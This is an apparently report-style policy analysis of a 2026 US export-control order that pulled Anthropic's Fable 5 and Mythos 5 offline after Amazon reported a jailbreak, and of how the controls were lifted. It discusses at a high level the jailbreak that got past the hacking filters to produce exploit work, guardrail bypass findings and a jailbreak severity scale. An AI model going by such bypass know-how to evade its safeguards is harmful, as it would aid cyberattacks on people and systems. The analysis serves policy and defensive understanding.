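Their other evidence is usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that 18-month rise happened before Fable 5 was publicly known. The two figures may also not be comparable, since the first covers all traffic and the second covers only the most popular models. OpenRouter's users choose a model for each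 request, often on price, so their choices are a poor guide to what a German insurer will do.

Graylin and Rosenwasser do not compare Chinese models' share just before and just after 12 June with its earlier trend, which would be a useful test of the order's effect. They also cite national AI projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Qwen, but do not show that either government chose it because of the order. Anthropic's revenue kept rising in the third quarter, which suggests that customers did not rush to Chinese rivals.

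So the evidence supports a claim about publicity, but not yet one about market share. A later effect on market share remains plausible, because a ministry that decided in June to avoid American models might take a year or more to sign a contract with another supplier.

Chinese commentators did more than call American models unreliable. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai examined what the order revealed about the gap between AI companies' safety claims and their commercial interests.

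### The case for retaliation

The suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic began when the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in that dispute, violating the First Amendment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the blacklisting, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The August ruling did not cover the export controls, which came from a different department under a different law, but its finding of retaliation makes it easier to believe that they were also meant as punishment.

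Some officials also openly disliked Anthropic. Two days after the order, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, posted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that "every passing day" proved it right. His department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan recall that David Sacks, who defended the order in public, had earlier called the company "woke" and said it employed "leftists".

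Hegseth's post is weaker evidence than it looks, because celebrating the decision doesn't necessarily mean he caused it. In the published accounts, Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick and Trump made the decision.

Anthropic found in tests that GPT-5.5 and several other models could produce what had alarmed officials about Fable 5, but the government put no controls on any of them. The R Street Institute argued that a real security policy would have applied to the whole industry. According to CEPA, the administration increased the pressure on Anthropic each time it refused a request.

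The officials' standard, that only Mythos-level models were dangerous enough to control, applied in June to Anthropic alone, so the same facts fit both explanations. By 1 July, OpenAI had limited the release of its most advanced model, GPT-5.6, and CEPA says it cited cybersecurity concerns from the White House. This is slight evidence against punishment of Anthropic as the only motive, since that motive would have given the administration no reason to raise such concerns with Anthropic's main rival. But OpenAI limited its release without receiving a letter like Lutnick's, so the comparison does not show equal treatment.

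### The case for a security motive

The officials had been worried about Mythos for two months before Amazon called. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos Preview and General Rudd's reported account of the test on classified systems gave them grounds. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, also called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and said he agreed with the administration, according to Steptoe.

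The NSA reportedly pushed for export controls before Fable 5 went on sale, which suggests that at least one agency was alarmed before the jailbreak and before Friday's argument with Amodei. It also suggests that Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so its view is not wholly separate from the earlier dispute. Christakis notes that, according to the New York Times, the agency took no part in the decision.

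Sacks presented the order as a solvable technical matter. He wrote over the weekend that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities, that the problem "should be easily resolved", and that the next move was Anthropic's. Such a statement is easy to make, and he was hardly neutral. But the government did lift the controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon's label stayed in place for months. The controls were the more damaging of the two, so it would be odd for officials to lift them first if they had meant them to continue the same punishment.

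Christakis also relays a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. This may be the strongest evidence about motive, since officials who had wanted only a pretext would not have felt misled. The report is second-hand, though, and officials who regretted the order had a reason to blame the document.

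The officials who acted on 12 June probably sincerely thought Fable 5 was dangerous, and were probably at least partly wrong about what Amazon had found. The record also shows real hostility towards Anthropic, but nothing public ties that hostility to the decision. Both motives could easily have contributed, since officials who trusted the company might have given Amodei a weekend to investigate instead of 90 minutes.

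Settling the dispute over motives would require the messages officials exchanged on 11 and 12 June or the results of the tests the government says it ran. Krikorian writes that the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order. If so, the people best placed to support the security case could not do so publicly.

### Whether a control on a hosted model can work

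Even an export control imposed for its stated reasons may achieve nothing. The R Street Institute argued that export controls depend on physical goods, since inspectors can check a machine's serial number or visit the warehouse where it is supposed to be. A customer of a cloud service has only an account, and can disguise their location with cheap software. An American could also forward Fable 5's answers to somebody abroad.

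This is a good argument against sorting a model's users by nationality, but a poor one against switching a model off. A shutdown is more effective than any control inspectors have had over machine tools. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on servers it controlled, and within about five hours of the letter nobody could use the model, in the United States or abroad.

Lutnick's order is usually compared with the encryption controls of the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it at home. Christakis sees the same division in the order. Once a programmer has published encryption code, anyone can copy it, and no later order can retrieve the copies. The government can reverse the release of Fable 5 more fully because customers never had a copy of the model. The comparison would fit much better if someone stole the model's weights, because the thief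 could keep running it after Anthropic had shut down its servers.

Encryption is a better guide to how buyers respond. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department and later wrote CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, lists encryption, night-vision equipment and communications satellites as cases in which strict American controls encouraged foreign customers to find or build alternatives. The alternatives may be worse at first, but their sales pay for better ones. Reinsch doesn't think loose controls are safe either, because widely sold technology eventually reaches China and Russia. He prefers to "run faster", though he sees no clearly right answer.

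Spyware is closer to Fable 5 in one respect, because the same tools can serve attackers and defenders. In 2015 the Commerce Department proposed export controls on "intrusion software", and security researchers objected that the wording would cover their ordinary work. The department's 2021 rule made exceptions for much of that work. But spyware companies sell specialised products to a few customers, so a rule can describe the product and the buyers. Fable 5 could write exploits and help with homework, so a rule covering the whole model restricts both uses.

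Switching off a hosted model also affects only that model. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". According to Krikorian, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at one of the UK AI Security Institute's attack simulations, and Mythos Preview succeeded in three. He also points to Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, which Chinese companies released around the time of the ban. Anyone can download their weights, so the lesson of encryption applies fully to them. Krikorian acknowledges that none of this shows they matched Mythos.

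If they didn't, switching Fable 5 off could still gain some time. CEPA expects Chinese models to match it within months. One official said the government was repairing its own systems, and a few weeks might help with that. But defenders everywhere would need to use those weeks to fix their software, and the order had also taken away Mythos 5, the model Anthropic had built for that job.

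## How the controls were lifted, 13 June to 1 July

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In that time Anthropic built a filter against the technique in Amazon's report and made three broadly worded promises to the government. Little in the public record suggests that Fable 5 was much more dangerous on 12 June than on 30 June. The talks changed more, as the two sides went from arguing about how bad one jailbreak was to working out how to grade jailbreaks in general.

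### The talks in Washington

Trump had put Lutnick in charge of the dispute, according to Quartz (2026). Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reports that Lutnick and Cairncross held several long calls with Anthropic over the weekend of 13 and 14 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, led the talks for the company with Sarah Heck, its head of public policy. Amodei stayed out of them. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) cite people familiar with the talks who thought his absence reduced friction, which seems plausible given the phone calls of 12 June. Lutnick had addressed the original order to Amodei, but he sent both letters lifting it to Brown.

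The first in-person meeting took place at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Anthropic flew in Logan Graham, head of the team that attacks the company's own models, and Nicholas Carlini, a senior security researcher. They met researchers from CAISI and staff from Cairncross's office, while Lutnick phoned in from the G7 summit in Evian, France. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic again said the concerns were overblown, and officials still believed users could disable enough of Fable 5's guardrails to reach the hacking abilities of Mythos.

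Accounts of how the meeting ended differ slightly. A person close to the talks said the two sides were not yet discussing an end to the restrictions, according to AFP's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (2026). WIRED's source said Commerce was willing to find a way to bring Fable 5 back for consumers, but probably only once Anthropic had fully resolved the jailbreak concerns. Both accounts can be true if Commerce had stated that goal but had not offered terms for reaching it.

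Anthropic could meet the "fully resolved" condition fairly quickly if it meant blocking the technique Amazon had found, but no company could meet it if it meant a model that nobody could jailbreak. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at Commerce's own standards agency, NIST, published a proof that same month that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes.

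Officials seem to have accepted this within days. On 18 June, Politico reported that the White House and Anthropic were drafting a common way to judge jailbreaks and guide any government intervention. They would consider how far someone had got past the safeguards, what abilities this exposed and the practical consequences. The talks reflected an understanding that no model can be completely immune to jailbreaks, a point Anthropic had made in its defence on 12 June. Other AI companies and national leaders made the same point at the G7 that week.

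That was a concession, since officials had reportedly been insisting on unbreakable guardrails the weekend before. Politico relied on two unnamed officials, who had some reason to make the talks sound constructive, but their account is consistent with the two later letters, neither of which is known to require a model that nobody can jailbreak.

On 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5's return, although other agencies had already decided it was safe. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Before the order, the White House had asked the NSA to help review Amazon's findings, and the agency had agreed that the model's guardrails could be stripped away, according to WIRED. There is no public account of how either the Pentagon or the NSA was persuaded, or whether Lutnick went ahead without them. One source credited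 him and Bessent with calming the dispute, and an administration source now said Anthropic had "worked positively with the government".

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On Friday 26 June he lifted them on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and on Tuesday 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes much of the 26 June letter, and Spencer Fane sets out the main terms of the 30 June letter.

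| Clause | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Models freed | Mythos 5 only | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Who no longer needs a licence | Organisations in Annex A, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees | Everyone the 12 June letter covered |
| Stated grounds | Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", and Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate | Anthropic had made three commitments |
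| What Anthropic agreed to | Work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models | Look for security risks and deal with them; cooperate with officials on standards and protocols, for later releases as well as these; report malicious activity |
| What Lutnick reserved | The right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances change, and to change the annex "at any time" | The right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

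Mythos 5 came back first, even though it lacks the hacking filters that Amazon's researchers had got around in Fable 5. Commerce could check a list of known organisations much more easily than it could check the public. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic called them "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". About 200 organisations had belonged to Glasswing before the order, so many members were still waiting, including the foreign ones.

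Lutnick's wording also shows that officials had come to think of the June controls as a ban on everyone. He wrote that he would now "permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, but an American engineer at an American bank in Ohio had never needed a licence to use it. Legally, the first letter helped such a bank only with its foreign employees and anything it did abroad.

The exemption for Anthropic's own foreign staff covered only Mythos 5, so a British researcher at Anthropic could again work on the unfiltered version but, on paper, still needed a licence for Fable 5. This gap lasted four days and probably made little practical difference. But a department worried about the underlying technology would probably not have exempted Mythos 5 alone, because anyone with access to its weights also has Fable 5's.

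Anthropic's obligations to the government grew as the controls were lifted. In the first letter, Lutnick recorded a promise about two named models. In the second, the promise extended to future releases, so Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on models that no order had ever covered. The phrase "work with" is vague and gives the government no veto, but Anthropic is likely to interpret it broadly after losing its best product for 18 days.

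The threat to reimpose controls "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" was also new. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The clause probably adds less legal power than it seems to, because if the first order was lawful, Lutnick could have sent another without reserving the right. It does tie that power to Anthropic's behaviour, but the detailed terms of the commitments are secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether an accusation of breach was fair.

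On the night of the order, an official had said Fable 5 must stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. No published account of either letter mentions this condition.

### Anthropic's four published commitments

On 30 June Anthropic also announced four commitments of its own, which are easy to confuse with the three in Lutnick's letter. Spencer Fane treats the four as the practical details of those three. The two sets overlap, but Anthropic described its four as a mix of work it was already doing and new proposals.

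Most importantly, when a model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, chosen government partners will be able to test the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them. Anthropic did not say how long the partners would have for testing, or what would happen if they objected.

Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response and its reports on attackers before publishing those reports. It will take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's June executive order set up. The promise to report jailbreaks and misuse most closely matches the letter, in which Anthropic agreed to inform the government of malicious activity.

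The third commitment is to joint research, with dedicated teams and what Anthropic called a significant amount of computing power. None of the letter's three terms clearly requires this, so if Anthropic later cut the computing power, Lutnick would have trouble calling it a breach of the letter, unless the undisclosed terms include it. The last commitment is to work towards a voluntary security standard for all developers of leading models, which Anthropic can't deliver alone.

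The commitment to early access is the most relevant to the events of 12 June. Anthropic says the government tested and approved Fable 5 before launch, yet officials were alarmed within three days of its release. More testing would help only if the testers' conclusions reached the officials who could take the model offline, and none of the published commitments addresses that.

### What changed in Fable 5

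Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. As with the earlier filters, Opus 4.8 answers any request that the classifier blocks.

This was a narrow repair, since the 99% figure applies to one specific technique. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts the figure covers or how the classifier copes with variations, and a determined attacker whose request is blocked will usually reword it. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the figure, but Anthropic claimed only that CAISI had tested the safeguards and thought highly of them.

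When someone tries Amazon's technique on the repaired Fable 5, the request falls back to Opus 4.8, which matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison tests. If those tests are right, the new classifier barely limits what attackers can do. It does stop them from using this technique on Fable 5, which would matter if the technique also worked for harder tasks. The officials feared that it did, but nobody has shown publicly whether they were right.

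Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It said it would refine the classifier but gave no figure for the increase. Resilient Cyber reported running into a filter after the model returned, when asking Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks, and ending up with Opus 4.8. It isn't clear which classifier was responsible.

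Public access resumed on Wednesday 1 July through Anthropic's website and coding tools, and for developers who build on its models. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services was to follow as quickly as possible. Anthropic announced no identity checks, which Axios had raised as a possible condition of Fable 5's return. Subscribers got worse terms than at launch. Anthropic had included the model in several paid plans at no extra cost until 22 June, but subscribers had it for only about three days before it went offline. Now most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it.

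Mythos 5 took longer to return in full. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing members, American and foreign, and gave no date. This is a little surprising, because Lutnick had just ended the licence requirement for everyone. Anthropic was apparently holding back by agreement, perhaps because it had promised to work with the government on releases. If so, the promise restricted access in practice from the first day.

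### CAISI's view of the safeguards

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. The earlier safeguards were in place when Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, ordered the models off the market.

CAISI has not published its results, so the public knows its view only through Anthropic, which benefits from it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it suggests that the government's own specialists saw no general failure in Fable 5's defences and that the repair fixed a detail. That would weaken the case for the order. But Anthropic did not say when CAISI tested the earlier safeguards. If the tests took place after 12 June, Lutnick did not have the results when he signed the letter.

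Guardrails described as "extraordinarily strong" may still not be strong enough. The UK's AI Security Institute had made substantial progress against the earlier guardrails within days. The NSA answered a different question from CAISI when it said that someone could strip the guardrails away, since even the best guardrails available can fail against one particular technique.

CAISI's reported view is a stronger argument against the length of the shutdown than against officials' concern on 12 June. Amazon's report gave officials grounds to ask for a few days of testing, which CAISI was well placed to do. If CAISI's researchers found that the old safeguards were excellent and the known bypass was minor, the case for keeping Fable 5 offline depended on something other than the quality of its filters. Officials may have needed the time to agree among themselves, and they may also have wanted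 Anthropic's commitments before lifting the controls.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On 30 June, Anthropic outlined a scale for grading jailbreaks, and it published a fuller draft by 3 July. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The report that set off the shutdown came from one of these companies. Politico had described a joint effort with the White House, but Anthropic names only industry partners and credits the government with feedback.

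The full name is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. Testers score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could already do this with other tools or weaker models | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many targets and kinds of attack |
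| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

They add the four scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, it is CJS-0 and the scoring stops there. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, is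 CJS-0.

The total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic allows assessors to raise but never to lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique itself is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

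Anthropic has said much less about what should follow from a score. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid or banking system, it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. It has not said how it would respond at each of the lower levels, or at what level it would take a model offline. The last omission is a large one, because on 12 June Anthropic faced a demand to take a model offline.

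### Scoring the Amazon finding

As an unofficial illustration, Anthropic's comparison tests suggest a score of zero for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. That zero is enough to make the rating CJS-0.

An official who distrusted those tests might give the finding a low score above zero and go on to score the rest. Breadth would also score above zero, since Fable 5 reportedly found bugs in at least four programs. Ease of weaponisation would get a middling score, because the technique was reportedly simple but the researchers had to do several steps by hand. Discoverability would start low because Amazon had reported the technique privately, though a simple trick may not stay secret for long. The total would probably be low or medium, and a high or critical rating would be hard to justify from the public descriptions.

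So the result depends mostly on the first criterion, which Anthropic and the White House were arguing about on 12 June. The scale would have given both sides something specific to check, though it would not have ended the argument. Running Amazon's tasks on a few other models might take a day or two, but Anthropic did not publish its results until 30 June.

The scale can give a dangerous jailbreak a zero if testers score only what it has already produced and its first users tried it on easy problems. CNAS proposed a better method on 26 June, in which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported attack, along with variants of it, and run them against models from across the industry before judging the severity. The government would then choose a response to match, ranging from patching the jailbreak, to limiting access to verified users, to cutting off the public. On 12 June, the government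 had cut off the public without first trying the milder responses.

Anthropic's July post also complicates its claim that the finding was minor. The post sorted hacking-related requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Finding flaws that other models can already find went into a low-risk group, much of which Anthropic would prefer to allow. Developing exploits went into a high-risk group, second only to prohibited uses, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The exploit demonstration belonged in that high-risk group by type of task, and it scores zero only because weaker models could write the same exploit. That is a good reason for a low score, but an official who read both parts of the post could fairly ask why Anthropic blocks in Fable 5 what it considers harmless in Haiku 4.5.

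### How others received the scale

Security specialists mostly welcomed the idea, which Anthropic based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Their field has long used CVSS to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. But Resilient Cyber explains that many organisations used the scores to decide what to fix first, although a base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

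A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way. The same technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against one that answers customers' delivery questions, and none of the four criteria measures this difference directly.

Resilient Cyber also objects to who runs the scale, because companies that grade jailbreaks of their own models have a reason to grade them leniently. The author would prefer that it be run by an organization such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The author is a founding member of that scoring project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the companies' conflict of interest is real. Under Anthropic's draft, Anthropic could have scored Amazon's finding zero based on its own tests, and the White House would have had little reason to accept that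 score.

In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported the scale in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) and called on other developers to join the work and extend it beyond hacking. They were more worried about how reports reach companies. Anthropic had launched a programme through which anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may also report the jailbreak to other affected companies, and may publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. This programme doesn't pay, whereas Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks offers bounties but bars participants from disclosing their findings without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in openness to outside pressure after the shutdown, since chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks are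 at least as dangerous as hacking ones.

Anthropic still calls the severity scale an early draft. There is no public sign that the Commerce Department or any rival developer has adopted it.

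## Government control over model releases since July 2026

Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls when he lifted them on 30 June. Published accounts of later releases mention no other letter like the one he sent Anthropic. Officials have instead asked companies to show them new models before launch, under a framework that the White House has not published. In July the head of BIS told Congress that the bureau could still act against companies that stayed outside the framework.

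### The executive order of 2 June

The framework comes from the executive order on AI security that Trump signed ten days before the order to Anthropic. The administration had considered a stronger measure. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a security review of models before release, which he compared to the approval of new medicines (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order he signed in June as a scaled-back version of that draft.

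Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A company can ask whether a model it is developing meets that threshold. If the model does, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The company and officials also together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

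The 30 days in the order end on the day the company plans to give the model to trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. The public gets the model after the partners do, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves. A company that followed every step could therefore wait well over a month between giving its model to the government and selling it.

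Ten days after the order ruled out mandatory licensing, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. Lutnick's letter was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the order, but it didn't break its terms. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only the section that sets up the framework, and a later clause preserves any authority that a department already has by law, including Commerce's export powers under ECRA.

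*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form. The government had already signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May. CAISI also has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Rasser counts more than 40 evaluations by the centre. Ropes & Gray therefore overstates the order's novelty in calling it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The formal threshold and the NSA's leading role were new.

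The order has no provision for what happens if officials object to what they find. A company could hand over a model, hear the government's objections and release it anyway. Officials would then have to persuade the company or use some other power, and in June they used export controls.

The order also gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's most sensitive computer systems. That deadline fell on 2 July, two days after Lutnick lifted the controls. An official had said on the night of 12 June that Fable 5 had to stay locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government did this work. The timing is consistent with that estimate, but nobody involved has said the deadline decided when Fable 5 came back.

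### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company affected. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of partners at first. The two were the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

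OpenAI agreed, and the next day it gave around 20 companies a preview of the model's three versions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It released the model to the public on 9 July, the date that Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) had reported the day before.

OpenAI said that it had previewed the model's abilities to the government and was starting with a small group "at their request". According to Fortune (2026), it described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This is legally correct, because no known letter or rule required OpenAI to wait. But refusing would have been reckless, because the best models of Anthropic, its main rival, had been off the market for nearly two weeks, and officials were blaming Anthropic for refusing a request. *Fable's Return and Fallout*,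 an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the preview "government-mandated", which is too strong, since nobody has reported a threat to OpenAI.

It is also unclear who chose the 20 companies. Axios wrote that the government had approved their participation, while OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Officials had a veto if their approval was required, but not if OpenAI only told them which companies it had chosen. Anthropic had got into trouble over a similar uncertainty that spring, in the dispute over Glasswing's new members.

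In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". The preview lasted 13 days, compared with 18 for Lutnick's controls, but it probably did far less damage because no customer lost a product already in use. Asking before launch is therefore a better way for officials to get time to examine a model than imposing controls afterward.

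A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Lutnick had to cite legal powers in his letter, and Legion could sue over them. No comparable document is publicly known in OpenAI's case. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June would have struggled to find a government decision to contest, because the decision was formally OpenAI's.

Similarly, Google said on 21 July that it had made a security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, available to the government before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

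### Questions from Congress

In their 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members asked whether Commerce had sent other AI developers letters like the one Anthropic received, or intended to. They asked whether Commerce would consult the public first if it meant to apply the control generally. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether officials had asked the company to pause or repair the model voluntarily before the order. A documented answer to that last question would settle much of the dispute about the calls on 12 June.

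Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, took questions on the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter.

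Kessler's answer fairly describes how such letters normally work, but it does not address the objection that Congress required an interagency process before Commerce could use its emerging-technology power, one of Lutnick's two legal grounds. It also covers only formal sign-off. White House and Treasury officials were deeply involved on 11 and 12 June, and according to WIRED, the NSA helped review Amazon's findings. Several agencies took part in the decision, but no procedure required each one to record its view.

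Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked about the report that Andy Jassy had warned the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread. This is compatible with the press accounts, because Jassy's call could have prompted that evaluation.

When members asked whether BIS had carried out its own analysis, Kessler said that this work belonged to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, and that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". He was describing a general division of labour, and in the reported testimony he did not say that CAISI had examined Amazon's jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter, or what it had concluded.

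If CAISI supplied the evaluation, its view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that the centre considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Perhaps its researchers changed their minds after more testing, or Lutnick gave more weight to the one bypass than they did. CAISI also had less than a day between Amazon's report and the letter, and Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Kessler's testimony would be much more persuasive if a dated assessment supported it, even one with the technical details removed.

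Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government had any authority to make the next AI developer come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now knew it could do so if they bypassed the process in the June order.

This remark is the best evidence that the framework is less voluntary than its name suggests. Trump's order could not authorise a licensing system, but Kessler presented licensing under a separate power as the consequence of ignoring the order. He may have meant only that BIS could still act against a dangerous model if its developer had avoided testing, in which case a company could skip the review and release a harmless model without consequence. But Kessler did not make this distinction in the remarks that S&P Global quotes, and a cautious company's lawyers would assume that skipping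 the review could itself lead to a licensing requirement.

Taking part does not necessarily protect a company from an order either. According to Anthropic, the government tested Fable 5 before launch and explicitly approved it, and the letter arrived three days after the model went on sale. Companies have a strong reason to cooperate with officials, but no public assurance of what they will get in return.

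Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone. A Republican, Keith Self of Texas, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. BIS wanted $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. Kessler told Self that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", but he also expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases.

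### A framework that only its participants can read

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms, Forlini reported.

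The order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of the meeting, according to sources in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. OpenAI said in June that it was helping to develop the framework, so companies probably had some influence on the ideas before officials wrote the text.

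Officials planned to give details of the AI framework only to participating companies, according to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings and described them to Axios. By their account, it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and only certain employees may have access. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge.

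Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This is sensible after June, when the dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards rather than its raw abilities, which were no surprise to anyone who had seen Mythos Preview. Testers can't judge safeguards properly until they are nearly finished. But the published accounts of the framework cover only testing before release, and describe no procedure for a jailbreak discovered three days after launch, which was the problem on 12 June.

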